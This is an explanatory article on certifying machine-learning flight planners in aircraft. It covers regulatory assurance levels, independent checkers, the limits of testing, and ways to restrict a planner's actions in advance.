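# Certifying machine-learning planners in aircraft flight control under human oversight

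## What does a learned planner do in an aircraft?

A learned planner is a component trained by machine learning to propose an aircraft's next manoeuvre or route, such as a turn, a climb or a diversion to another airport. It does not move the control surfaces itself. Crews do this planning today, weighing weather, traffic, fuel and terrain, often in a hurry. A planner could help them or, in aircraft with a smaller crew, take over part of the planning.

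A learned planner is difficult to get approved. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that before a regulator accepts software for a commercial aircraft, the developers must connect its behaviour to documented requirements and show by test that it meets each one. They can connect very little of a trained planner's behaviour to requirements in this way. One response is to accept that the planner will remain partly unproven and to add safeguards that engineers can prove or at least examine: a limited list of actions, an independent checker, and a pilot who can refuse what the planner proposes.

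### From the control surfaces up to the route

Engineers usually describe vehicle control as a stack of layers, each of which passes commands to the one below and gets measurements back. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette et al., 2026) describes such a stack for spacecraft, with an operator's intent at the top, mission and path planners in the middle, and a low-level controller that sets thrust or wheel speeds at the bottom. Aircraft follow much the same pattern, and three layers are enough to show where a learned planner fits. The time scales below are typical orders of magnitude and vary by aircraft type.

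| Layer | What it settles | Typical time scale | Who or what does it in an airliner today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | Positions of the elevators, ailerons and rudder | Hundredths of a second | Flight-control computers, or the pilot's hands |
| Guidance | The bank, pitch and thrust that keep the aircraft on a given path | Tenths of a second to several seconds | Autopilot and autothrottle, or the pilot |
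| Planning | The path itself | Several seconds to many minutes | The crew, with a flight management computer and air traffic control |

Suppose a crew decides to turn 30 degrees to the right around a storm. The planning decision is a single number, the new heading. Guidance converts that number into a bank of perhaps 25 degrees and holds it until the aircraft reaches that heading, which takes about 15 seconds at 250 knots. Meanwhile, the inner loop adjusts the ailerons many times a second to correct for gusts.

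A learned planner sits in the top layer, where there is usually more time to catch an error. A wrong command in the inner loop acts on the aircraft before anyone could read it, but a wrong heading usually takes some seconds to become dangerous. In that time, a second computer can work out where the turn leads and a pilot may be able to object. However, correctness is harder to define in the top layer. It is simple to check whether an aileron reached the commanded angle, but two experienced captains may disagree about whether to fly around a storm or land before reaching it.

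In a hypothetical example, a regional jet with two pilots carries a learned planner. Every few seconds, the planner receives twenty numbers that describe altitude, speed, fuel, wind, the distance and bearing of nearby traffic and storms, and the height of the ground ahead. It scores nine actions and proposes the one with the highest score. The actions are to keep course, turn left or right by 15 or 30 degrees, climb or descend 1,000 feet, enter a holding pattern, or divert to a listed airport. On most flights, nearly every proposal will be to keep course.

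### How the planner gets its behaviour

The planner in the example is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training means finding good values for the weights.

In supervised learning, developers collect many situations and pair each with the right answer. For the nine-action planner, these might be moments from past flights, each paired with what the crew did next. The network produces its own answer, a formula measures how far that answer is from the recorded one, and the training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the gap. This repeats over a very large number of examples. Avionics News (2023) contrasts this with ordinary programming, where engineers write the software command by command.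 In machine learning, an algorithm tunes a statistical model on millions of images instead. For planning, the method is limited by the flight records, which contain a great many uneventful cruises and very few engine failures near a thunderstorm. What the crew did was also not always the best thing to do.

In reinforcement learning, the network learns by acting in a simulator instead of from recorded answers. After each action, the simulator returns the new situation and a reward, a number that the developers define to be high for outcomes they want (safe separation, little extra fuel) and low for outcomes they do not. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are the successive rewards and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum covers a whole sequence of actions, training can favour a small turn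 now over a steep one later, which makes the method attractive for planning. It has two well-known weaknesses. Hobbs and colleagues point out that training takes thousands to millions of simulated runs, so the simulator has to be simple enough to run fast, and a network that does well in it may fail in a real vehicle because of sensor noise or physical effects that the simulator left out. Training also maximises the reward as the developers defined it, even if that definition does not match what they intended.

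Either method can produce a network whose weights stay fixed once it enters service or one whose weights keep changing in flight. In its safety roadmap, the FAA, the United States regulator, calls the fixed kind "learned" and the changing kind "learning", and asks for a separate method of assurance for each. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap as saying that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its initial safety profile. For a learned system, developers can do the assurance work during design and validation, according to the roadmap as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News.

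Bas Gouverneur, chief executive of Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera-based cockpit aids, told Scerri in an interview that the company trains its algorithm on one set of data, verifies it on another, then freezes it and loads it into the aircraft. Improved versions can follow as periodic updates. Retraining may change every weight, so each update is in effect a new network, and it is an open question how much of the evidence for the old one still applies. A planner that kept learning in flight would raise that question continuously, so for now only a frozen one looks like a realistic candidate for approval.

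### Why no line of code answers to a requirement

Suppose one requirement is that the planner shall not propose a descent that would bring the aircraft below the minimum safe altitude. A programmer would write a comparison that rules out "descend" if the present altitude minus 1,000 feet is less than the minimum. A reviewer can find that line of code, trace it to the requirement, and test it just above and just below the boundary.

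The network contains no such comparison. Whether it proposes a descent depends on all the weights and all twenty inputs. Hobbs and colleagues report that networks trained by reinforcement learning usually have two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units each. With twenty inputs and nine outputs, the smallest such network has about 2,000 adjustable numbers and the largest about 1.3 million. None of these numbers represents the altitude rule, and an engineer who changed a few of them to fix a bad descent might also alter a left turn in a different situation. In *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), Gouverneur describes "too many parameters for a human to control and trace".

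Developers can use ordinary methods to verify the code that performs the network's multiplications and additions. But the same code runs whether the weights are good or bad, so verifying it doesn't show whether the planner will propose a descent into a hillside.

A network with frozen weights is typically deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. This makes it repeatable, but AOPA's article goes too far in concluding that such a system is always predictable. Nobody knows the output for a given input before computing it, and there are far too many inputs to compute them all. If each of the twenty numbers in the example could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ situations, and a computer that tested a million every second would need about three million years. Engineers have better methods than testing every case, but those methods still have to make up for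 the lack of a trace from requirement to code.

### What surrounds the planner

Nobody can determine the planner's limits by reading its code, so the limits have to be imposed from outside. A restricted action set is the list or range of actions that the planner can propose in a given situation. If the jet is 600 feet above the minimum safe altitude, the set excludes "descend 1,000 feet", and no defect in the network can add it. This protection is meant to stop proposals that a written rule can exclude in advance.

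Many dangerous proposals are ordinary actions made unsafe by the circumstances. A 30-degree right turn is acceptable on almost any flight, but it is wrong when another aircraft is converging from the right. To stop such actions, a checker examines each proposal before the aircraft carries it out. The checker is a simpler component, developed and assured independently of the planner. In this example, it would project both tracks forward and find that they come too close. Its decision, called a verdict, can be to accept the proposal, change it, refuse it or refer it to the pilot. When it refuses, a fallback takes over, which is a manoeuvre or controller that engineers have already assured.

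A pilot has decision authority, the power to decide which action the aircraft carries out, because the list and the checker don't take everything into account. Suppose the planner proposes a diversion, and the checker accepts it because the airport is on the list, the runway is long enough and the fuel will last. If the crew has just heard on the radio that a disabled aircraft is blocking that runway, the pilot can reject the diversion.

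The three protections are not fully independent. If a faulty sensor reports that the jet is 1,000 feet higher than it is, "descend" stays on the list, the checker calculates that descending is safe, and the pilot sees a normal altitude on the display. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or error defeats several supposedly independent protections at once. Separately, a pilot who has accepted a hundred sound proposals may not check the next one carefully.

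### What is flying at the end of 2026

No civil aircraft appears to carry a learned planner in service. The clearest example of an approved trained network is a warning system, Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System for its E2 family of regional jets. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026), the system keeps recalculating during the final approach whether the available runway is long enough, based on the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capacity and the runway's condition. If the distance looks too short, the system alerts the crew, who decide whether to abandon the landing or, once on the ground, to brake differently.

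The Brazilian regulator, ANAC, announced in December 2025 that it had issued a special condition for this system, which adds requirements for a feature that the existing rules did not cover. ANAC describes the networks as frozen multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered type in the nine-action example, and says Embraer chose them because they calculate quickly with little memory. The European regulator, EASA, approved the system in July 2026, according to *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026). Neither Donald nor Le Journal de l'Aviation mentions neural networks, so ANAC is the only one of these sources for that detail. ANAC classifies the system as Level 1 and says that it only warns and does not intervene in the controls. On EASA's scale, Level 1 covers AI that supports a person's information-gathering, analysis or decisions, while automatic decisions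 or actions under human oversight begin at Level 2.

Camera detection of other aircraft was expected at about the same time. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* puts runway alerts first among the expected applications and traffic detection second. Certification of Daedalean's PilotEye, which detects gliders, birds and other hazards that may send no radio signal, has been delayed repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reports that the company expected it by early 2025. AOPA reports that PilotEye had passed two of four audits when the third began in summer 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager then spoke of a traffic-detection system that might be certified early in 2026. No approval seems to have been announced by December 2026.

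PilotEye is a perception aid, and the runway alert is close to one. Both estimate a fact, such as whether a glider is there or whether the aircraft can stop on the remaining runway, so developers can score the network against what turned out to be true. They can't score a planner's proposal this way, because whether a turn was good depends on what happens over the following minutes and on what the other eight actions would have led to. Embraer's approval is evidence that a regulator will accept a frozen network in a cockpit, but only weak evidence that one would accept a planner.

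Regulators do approve automation that flies the aircraft. AVweb's *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* reports that ANAC has certified software for the E195-E2 that controls pitch and bank during takeoff and the initial climb, once the pilots have advanced the thrust levers. The article does not mention machine learning, so the system is apparently not a learned one. Embraer does have a learned system, but according to published accounts it does not control the aircraft.

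The systems closest to a learned planner are still in development or research. FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew organise information and compare options, and in September 2026 it was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition, according to AVweb. The company says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, works with PYCASX, a research system for collision avoidance that uses neural networks for compression. Military test aircraft have flown under learned controllers, though outside the civil rules. EASA first covered reinforcement learning in its technical guidance in a draft it released for comment in June 2026.

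## What must be proved before a flight-control function is approved?

EASA's draft on reinforcement learning would add to a procedure that already applies to every system in an airliner. The procedure ends when the regulator approves the design of the whole aircraft and issues a type certificate, or approves a change to a design that already has one. A manufacturer that wanted to put the learned planner into the regional jet would apply for approval of such a change and would have to show that the jet still met the rules with the planner on board.

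The applicant and the regulator first settle which rules apply. For a new design, these are the specifications in force on the date of application, according to EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*. If they don't cover a feature, the regulator can add a special condition, as ANAC did for Embraer's runway alert. For a planner in a large aeroplane, the central rule is 25.1309, which has the same number in the American and European rules and covers most systems on board. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September, brought the American version close to the European one. The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes a method for meeting the rule. An applicant may propose another method, but few would choose to.

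### How much harm could the function do?

The applicant begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers and pilots go through each function of the aircraft and work out what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. They do this before considering how to build the function, so at this stage it makes no difference whether it will use a neural network.

Suppose the team does this for the nine-action planner. If the planner stops making proposals, the crew plans the flight as crews do today, with a little more work. If it proposes a pointless detour, the flight burns extra fuel. If it proposes a descent through cloud towards a mountain and the aircraft carries it out, everyone on board may die. The severity class of that last case depends on the rest of the design. If an autopilot flies every accepted proposal, the class is almost certainly the worst one. If a pilot has to enter each proposal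 by hand and has a minute to think about it, the applicant can argue for a milder class.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a milder case. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company and the FAA agreed on a low assurance level because a pilot decides what to do with the recommendation. The FAA limits this argument in its circular, which tells applicants to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and does not accept crew action in place of sound design. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to quantify pilot error.

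Each failure condition is then assigned a class, which sets how often the condition may occur. The values below, from the FAA's circular, are for large aeroplanes. The last column gives the development assurance level (DAL) for a function that could cause the condition by itself.

| Class | Effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
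| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

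These probabilities are averages over the whole life of an aircraft type. If 1,000 jets each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours, and a condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 6% chance of ever happening to any of them.

The figure of one in a billion comes from fairly rough estimates. According to the FAA's circular, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record. It adds that a calculated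 probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur.

The applicant must also show that no single failure can lead to a catastrophic condition, whatever the calculation's result. The FAA defines a single failure as any failure, or any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent of one another. The faulty altitude sensor that misleads the planner, the checker and the pilot together therefore counts as a single failure.

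### From severity to a development assurance level

Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a circuit fails, and combine these rates to see whether a failure condition stays within its limit. They can't do this for a mistake in a requirement or a program, which is present in every aircraft of the type from the first flight and takes effect whenever the triggering circumstances occur. The FAA's circular calls this an error rather than a failure. Developers can find errors in simple systems by testing everything. According to the circular, exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so developers use development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the effects would be worse.

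The DAL sets that rigour. It is not a failure rate, and nobody has shown by measurement that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The industry reasons that careful, documented and independently checked work leaves few dangerous errors. Airliners have a good record with such software, but we cannot tell from it how much any one practice contributed.

Four documents describe most of the work.

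| Document | Covers | Current edition | European equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B | Development of the aircraft and its systems | December 2023 | ED-79B |
| ARP4761A | Methods of safety assessment | December 2023 | ED-135 |
| DO-178C | Software | December 2011 | ED-12C |
| DO-254 | Electronic hardware | April 2000 | ED-80 |

Some regulators have not yet formally adopted the newest editions. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from a company that sells tools for this work, reports that the FAA still formally recognises the older ARP4754A, although an FAA list from 2026 treats that recognition as covering what matters in the new edition. In Europe, EASA's memorandum *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) cites the new edition in its guidance, but such memoranda are not formally adopted means of compliance. An applicant in 2026 would do well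 to agree on the edition with the regulator early.

### What DO-178C requires

Under ARP4754B, engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software or hardware. DO-178C then applies to the software. It lists objectives, such as showing that the code complies with the requirements, and leaves developers some choice in how to meet them. The number of objectives depends on the software's level.

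| Level | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |

Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work. Traceability requires that developers be able to follow each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no matching requirement is suspect because nobody can say what it is for. The tests must also include abnormal cases, such as invalid inputs.

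The last column of the table describes structural coverage. Developers run tests written from the requirements and measure which parts of the code execute. Suppose the software removes "descend" from the list if the aircraft is low and is not on an approach to land. Level B requires tests in which this decision is true and tests in which it is false. Level A also requires evidence that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests here: low and not on approach (descend is removed), low and on approach (it stays), and high and not on approach (it stays). A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, which for large n is far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations.

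If part of the code never runs during these tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Coverage therefore helps to show that the software has no unintended functions. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) centres its discussion of learned components on this purpose.

When the evidence is complete, the applicant declares that the design complies, and the regulator decides whether it agrees. The regulator checks only some of the evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) introduced criteria for choosing which demonstrations EASA verifies and how exhaustively. EASA would presumably look closely at a planner unlike anything approved before.

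### Which objectives lose their meaning for a neural network

Structural coverage is the measure that most clearly loses its value when applied to a neural network. The program that runs the nine-action network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and passes the result on, so a single flight situation runs nearly every statement. In many networks, the loop contains one decision, which replaces negative sums with zero, and with hundreds of units, one test will almost certainly produce both negative and positive sums. The developers could therefore report full coverage after a single test, a point Bezzecchi and colleagues also make. The measurement would be correct but worthless, because it covers only the loop and not the weights.

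Developers can achieve only part of the required traceability for a machine-learning planner. They can treat the trained weights as the detailed design and show that the code in the aircraft reproduces them exactly. They can also trace the planner's general requirements to tests. But they can't trace any requirement to particular weights. This also limits independent review, because a second engineer can check the training data and test results but can't find a mistake by reading the weights.

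Much of DO-178C still applies. The developers have to show that the program fits in memory, finishes in time, gives the same numbers on the aircraft's computer as on the computer they trained it on, and is the version they tested.

Industry and regulators agreed some years ago that the existing standards leave a gap. In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, the bodies that publish ARP4754B and its European twin, set up a joint committee on AI. Its first publication was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), known as the statement of concerns (AIR6988 in the United States, ER-022 in Europe). The committee assessed whether the existing standards for systems, software and hardware fit the way developers build machine-learning components. SAE International and EUROCAE's *Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment* (2025), a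 set of slides presented to the FAA, summarizes the gap: conventional engineering starts from human knowledge written down as requirements, while machine learning starts from data and produces a model that people can neither understand directly nor trace to a functional need.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the statement. Gaps in the training data can produce unintended behaviour that ordinary verification is poor at finding. A component whose performance developers describe in probabilities also fits poorly with systems that they expect to be exactly right. The conclusion is that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. Both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns.

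A learned planner is hard to certify because its errors fit neither the methods for hardware failures nor those for software errors. Developers can find and remove errors in conventional software, whereas a trained network usually has a known rate of wrong answers that further training may reduce but seldom eliminates. Suppose the developers measure one unsafe proposal in 10,000 flight hours. No part has broken, and there is no line of code to correct. Regulators and the joint committee are writing new rules for learned components, but a manufacturer can also change the design so that an unsafe proposal does less harm.

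### How a checker changes the level

ARP4754 lets developers take the architecture into account when they assign levels. They look for every combination of functions whose errors could together cause a failure condition. If one function can cause a catastrophe by itself, it has to be Level A. If it takes errors in two independent functions, developers can develop one to Level A and the other to a lower level, but no lower than C, or develop both to Level B. For a hazardous condition, they can develop one to Level B and the other to a lower level, but no lower than D, or develop both to Level C. These combinations come from ARP4754A, the edition that the FAA formally recognises. The 2023 revisions moved the detailed method to ARP4761A.

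Level C is the minimum for the lesser function, which may need a higher level depending on the worst thing it can do alone. For example, if the planner could propose steep turns so often that it overloaded the crew and created a hazardous condition, even with the checker working perfectly, the planner would have to be Level B. Dividing the planner into smaller parts doesn't avoid the minimum, which applies to every part that contributes to the catastrophic condition.

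In the regional jet, a fatal descent requires two errors, one by the planner in proposing it and one by the checker in accepting it. The natural choice is a Level A checker and a Level C planner. The component that blocks rejected plans and the fallback that takes over also need a high level, since an error in either could cause an accident even when the checker correctly rejects a plan. Engineers can hope to meet Level A for a checker made of a few hundred comparisons and a projection of the flight path. ASTM, another standards body, has a standard for this arrangement, which it calls run-time assurance. One benefit it lists is that developers can use functions for which they may be unable to obtain the usual DO-178 or DO-254 evidence.

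Using two Level B components appears to be ruled out for now. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only learned components with no Level A or B items, and the 2025 draft of the joint committee's standard also stops at Level C. For a catastrophic condition, that leaves only Level C for the planner, which is the lowest level the architecture rules allow. EASA may not accept even this, because Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that it allows no reduction in level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. An applicant would have to argue that an independent checker justifies a lower level, and no published approval of a planner shows whether EASA would agree.

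The applicant must prove that the planner and the checker are independent. They should have different requirements and designs, which is easy to arrange when one ranks nine actions and the other predicts a path. But they may still rely on the same altitude sensor, terrain map, or mistaken assumption about how fast the jet can climb when it is heavy. Under the FAA's circular, applicants must look for common causes of failure, including sensors that feed several systems and errors in requirements, and should pay particular attention to causes that affect both a system and its safeguard. If the applicant can't rule these out, the planner and the checker count as one function, and the planner returns to Level A.

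The 2024 version of 25.1309 adds a requirement that applicants eliminate latent failures where practical and limit the rest. A checker that has silently stopped working is what the FAA calls a latent failure, because it has no effect until the planner makes a bad proposal. One accepted way to limit such a failure is to show that it can't stay hidden for more than one flight, for instance with a self-test before each departure. Another is to keep the chance that the failure is present at any time below one in a thousand. By the circular's calculation, the other failure may then occur no more than about once in a million hours if the two together are to stay within 10⁻⁹.

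### Small aeroplanes and drones

The targets are less strict for small aeroplanes, which the FAA's guidance, AC 23.1309-1E, divides into four classes. For a catastrophic condition, the guidance allows a probability of about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and requires only Level C in the lightest single-engine types, tightening to 10⁻⁹ and Level A for commuter aircraft. The targets are looser partly because few people are on board, most fatal accidents in such aircraft have causes other than system failures, and cheaper approval puts more useful equipment into cockpits. According to Lectromec, an engineering company, applicants for small aircraft can sometimes argue from similarity to an approved design. That argument is not available for a learned planner, because no similar design has been approved.

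Small aircraft do not always have an easier target to meet. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ target to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

Regulators assess drones differently because nobody is on board and the harm depends mostly on what is below. European regulators and several others use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. The operator first rates the risk on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, then rates the chance of meeting other aircraft. Precautions such as a parachute can lower the ground risk rating. The two ratings give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. The SAIL determines how strong the evidence must be for a list of objectives covering design, maintenance,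 crew training and procedures.

In version 2.5 of SORA, each step up the SAIL scale corresponds to a tenfold lower rate of losing control, from about one loss per ten flight hours at SAIL I to one per million at SAIL VI. The same planner could therefore need very little evidence on a small drone over farmland and a great deal on a large one over a city. At SAIL V and VI, the methods are close to those for crewed aircraft. Jama Software reports that EASA recognises ARP4754B for drones at these levels, with some tailoring.

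### Why testing alone cannot show one in a billion

A manufacturer that relies on testing instead of an argument about process must test the planner for about 3/λ hours without a dangerous error to claim, with 95% confidence, that such errors occur at a rate below λ per hour. This assumes that the average error rate is constant. A planner with a rate of exactly λ then has a probability of e^(−λT) of making no dangerous errors in T hours. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ.

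At SAIL III, where the target is one loss of control in 1,000 hours, this comes to 3,000 hours without a failure, which a few drones can fly in a year. For a catastrophic condition in an airliner, it comes to 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. A fleet of 25,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year with the planner, would need 40 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network would restart the count.

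Butler and Finelli drew this conclusion for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined alternatives, such as statistical models that predict future reliability from the errors already found, and found that none avoided the need for impossibly long tests. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a record without failures should give us. If we have no other information, a system that has run for T hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another T. A million hours without failure is therefore very weak evidence that the system will run for a billion.

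Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, and a planner can fly in a simulator. A thousand machines, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. However, the formula assumes that the tests resemble real flying, including the rare situations in which accidents happen. If the simulator leaves out a type of windshear, or its pilots and controllers never misunderstand each other, running it for more hours does not correct the omission. Simulation is a good way to find bad proposals, but the rate it measures applies to the simulated world.

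A planner and a checker can each do well in separate tests and still fail together too often. Suppose the planner makes an unsafe proposal once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one unsafe proposal in 100,000. Testers could confirm the first figure in about 30,000 hours and the second with about 300,000 prepared unsafe proposals. If the two err independently, the combined rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. But if one in a thousand of the planner's unsafe proposals comes from a wrong altitude reading that also misleads the checker, these cases alone occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several versions of a program side by side, because showing by testing that the versions fail independently takes about as long as testing the whole system.

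## How can a planner's actions be restricted in advance?

A manufacturer can make some proposals impossible, which lowers the rate of unsafe ones without improving the network. Ordinary software removes the excluded actions, so developers can assure this part of the system by the usual methods. The protection depends on how well the engineers have described the dangers.

### Lists, libraries and limits

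The simplest way to restrict a planner is to let it choose only from a short list of actions. The nine-action planner can't propose a 90-degree turn because none of its outputs stands for one. Some research networks for collision avoidance choose among only five advisories. With so few actions, engineers can study each one at many aircraft weights, speeds and altitudes.

A manoeuvre library limits the planner to a set of manoeuvres that engineers define before the aircraft enters service. For each one, such as a 30-degree turn, the library stores the conditions in which it may begin, the state in which it ends, and the volume of air that the aircraft may pass through on the way, with an allowance for wind. Engineers establish these by simulation, flight test or proof. In flight, the planner chooses manoeuvres and their order, and one may follow another only if the first ends within the starting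 conditions of the second. The software then compares the stored volumes with terrain and traffic, which is easier than predicting a new path. However, the planner cannot use any manoeuvre that the engineers did not think to include.

If a planner produces numbers, engineers can limit their size and how fast they change. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes this for cars by making each steering command a bounded adjustment to the current wheel angle. Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, uses a related method for a simulated hypersonic aircraft. The 20 available commands form a grid of five angles of attack and four throttle settings. The software first checks commands one grid step from the last one, and checks more distant commands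 only if none of those is safe. A fixed rate limit would be simpler, but it could block a sharp turn in an emergency.

Geographic limits keep the aircraft inside or outside an area on the map. The planner has to begin a turn well before the boundary, because an aircraft with speed v and bank angle φ turns with a radius of v²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 250 knots and 25 degrees of bank, the radius is about 3.6 km, so a jet flying straight at a boundary must start its turn at least that far away, and earlier with a tailwind. Similar limits apply on the ground. In *Value-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning Framework for Taxiway Routing with Hierarchical Conflict-Aware Observations* (2026), a taxiing aircraft can go forward, stop, or turn left or right, and the software removes actions that conflict with the taxiway layout, the aircraft's heading, other aircraft or the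 runway rules.

Flight-envelope protection limits quantities such as bank, speed and angle of attack to values at which the aircraft stays controllable and intact. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners normally allow no more than 67 degrees of bank. This protection usually sits below the planning layer, so it would limit an excessive command from any source, but it would not stop a planner from flying the aircraft into terrain while staying within those limits.

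Engineers can also combine several limits in one calculation. *Safe Receding-Horizon Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Using Constrained Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Arenas-Uribe, Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2026) does this for altitude, geographic boundaries, obstacles, roll, flight-path angle and airspeed. The method uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the aircraft is safe and may fall only slowly as it nears zero. A common form of the rule is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant. If h is the height above the minimum altitude and α is 1 per minute, a jet 600 feet above the minimum may descend at no more than 600 feet per minute, and a jet 300 feet above it at no more than 300. The method combines the limits by using a smooth approximation to the smallest of the margins. The paper reports tests in simulated flights among obstacles in uncertain wind. The controller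 optimises its commands instead of learning them, but a barrier function could also limit a learned planner's commands.

### Typed commands for language-model planners

A planner based on a language model produces text, which could contain anything. Engineers can restrict this output with a schema, a file that lists the available commands and the type, unit and range of each parameter. A turn command might need a direction, left or right, and an angle, 15 or 30 degrees. The receiving program rejects any text that doesn't fit the schema. The program that runs the model can also enforce the schema during generation by blocking any piece of text that would break the format.

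Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, use such a schema for farm robots. To add a new type of robot, engineers change only the part of the file that defines its capabilities. When Zuzuárregui and Carpin tested an earlier planner of this kind, it occasionally produced correctly formatted missions that did not match what the user wanted. The same could happen in a cockpit. If a crew asks to divert to Genoa and the model writes "Geneva", the command is valid under any schema that lists both airports.

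Confusing units is a simpler source of error. An altitude recorded as 3,000 is about 9,800 feet if the unit is metres. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches a type and a unit to each record and lets a rules engine veto a learned model's proposal. The description comes from the company that built the system.

A correct format also doesn't make a command physically safe. In *SAGE-HAP* (2026), Luo, Huang and Alouini use a language model to schedule communications and computing on a simulated solar-powered platform at an altitude of about 20 km. The model does not choose the flight path. Its proposals follow a fixed schema, and separate software checks that each one leaves enough energy in the battery. Under heavy load and uncertain sunlight, the battery fell below its protected reserve in 1 of 50 runs with the energy check and in 47 of 50 without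 it. Whether a proposal left enough energy depended on the platform's state, which a fixed schema does not take into account.

### When is an action safe?

To decide which actions are safe in a given state, the software needs a model of what happens next. Let s be the present state, a an action and w a disturbance, such as a gust or an unexpected turn by another aircraft. The model f(s, a, w) gives the next state. If W is the set of disturbances that the engineers consider, the restricted action set is

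A(s) = { a : f(s, a, w) is in K for every w in W }.

K is a set of states that break no safety rule, and from every state in K, at least one action keeps the aircraft in K whatever disturbance in W occurs. Engineers call this a controlled invariant set. If the aircraft starts in K, it has at least one allowed action, and any allowed action leads to another state in K, where the same is true. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument by induction to show that a safe sequence of actions always exists.

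Suppose the jet is flying up a valley that is too narrow to turn in. The ridge at the end is three 30-second steps away, and the jet must gain 3,000 feet to clear it. A climb gains 1,000 feet per step. If the jet keeps its altitude for one step, it hits nothing and breaks no rule. But it can then gain only 2,000 feet before the ridge, so it can no longer clear it. A rule that checked only the next state would allow this, but with the right K, "climb" is the only allowed action.

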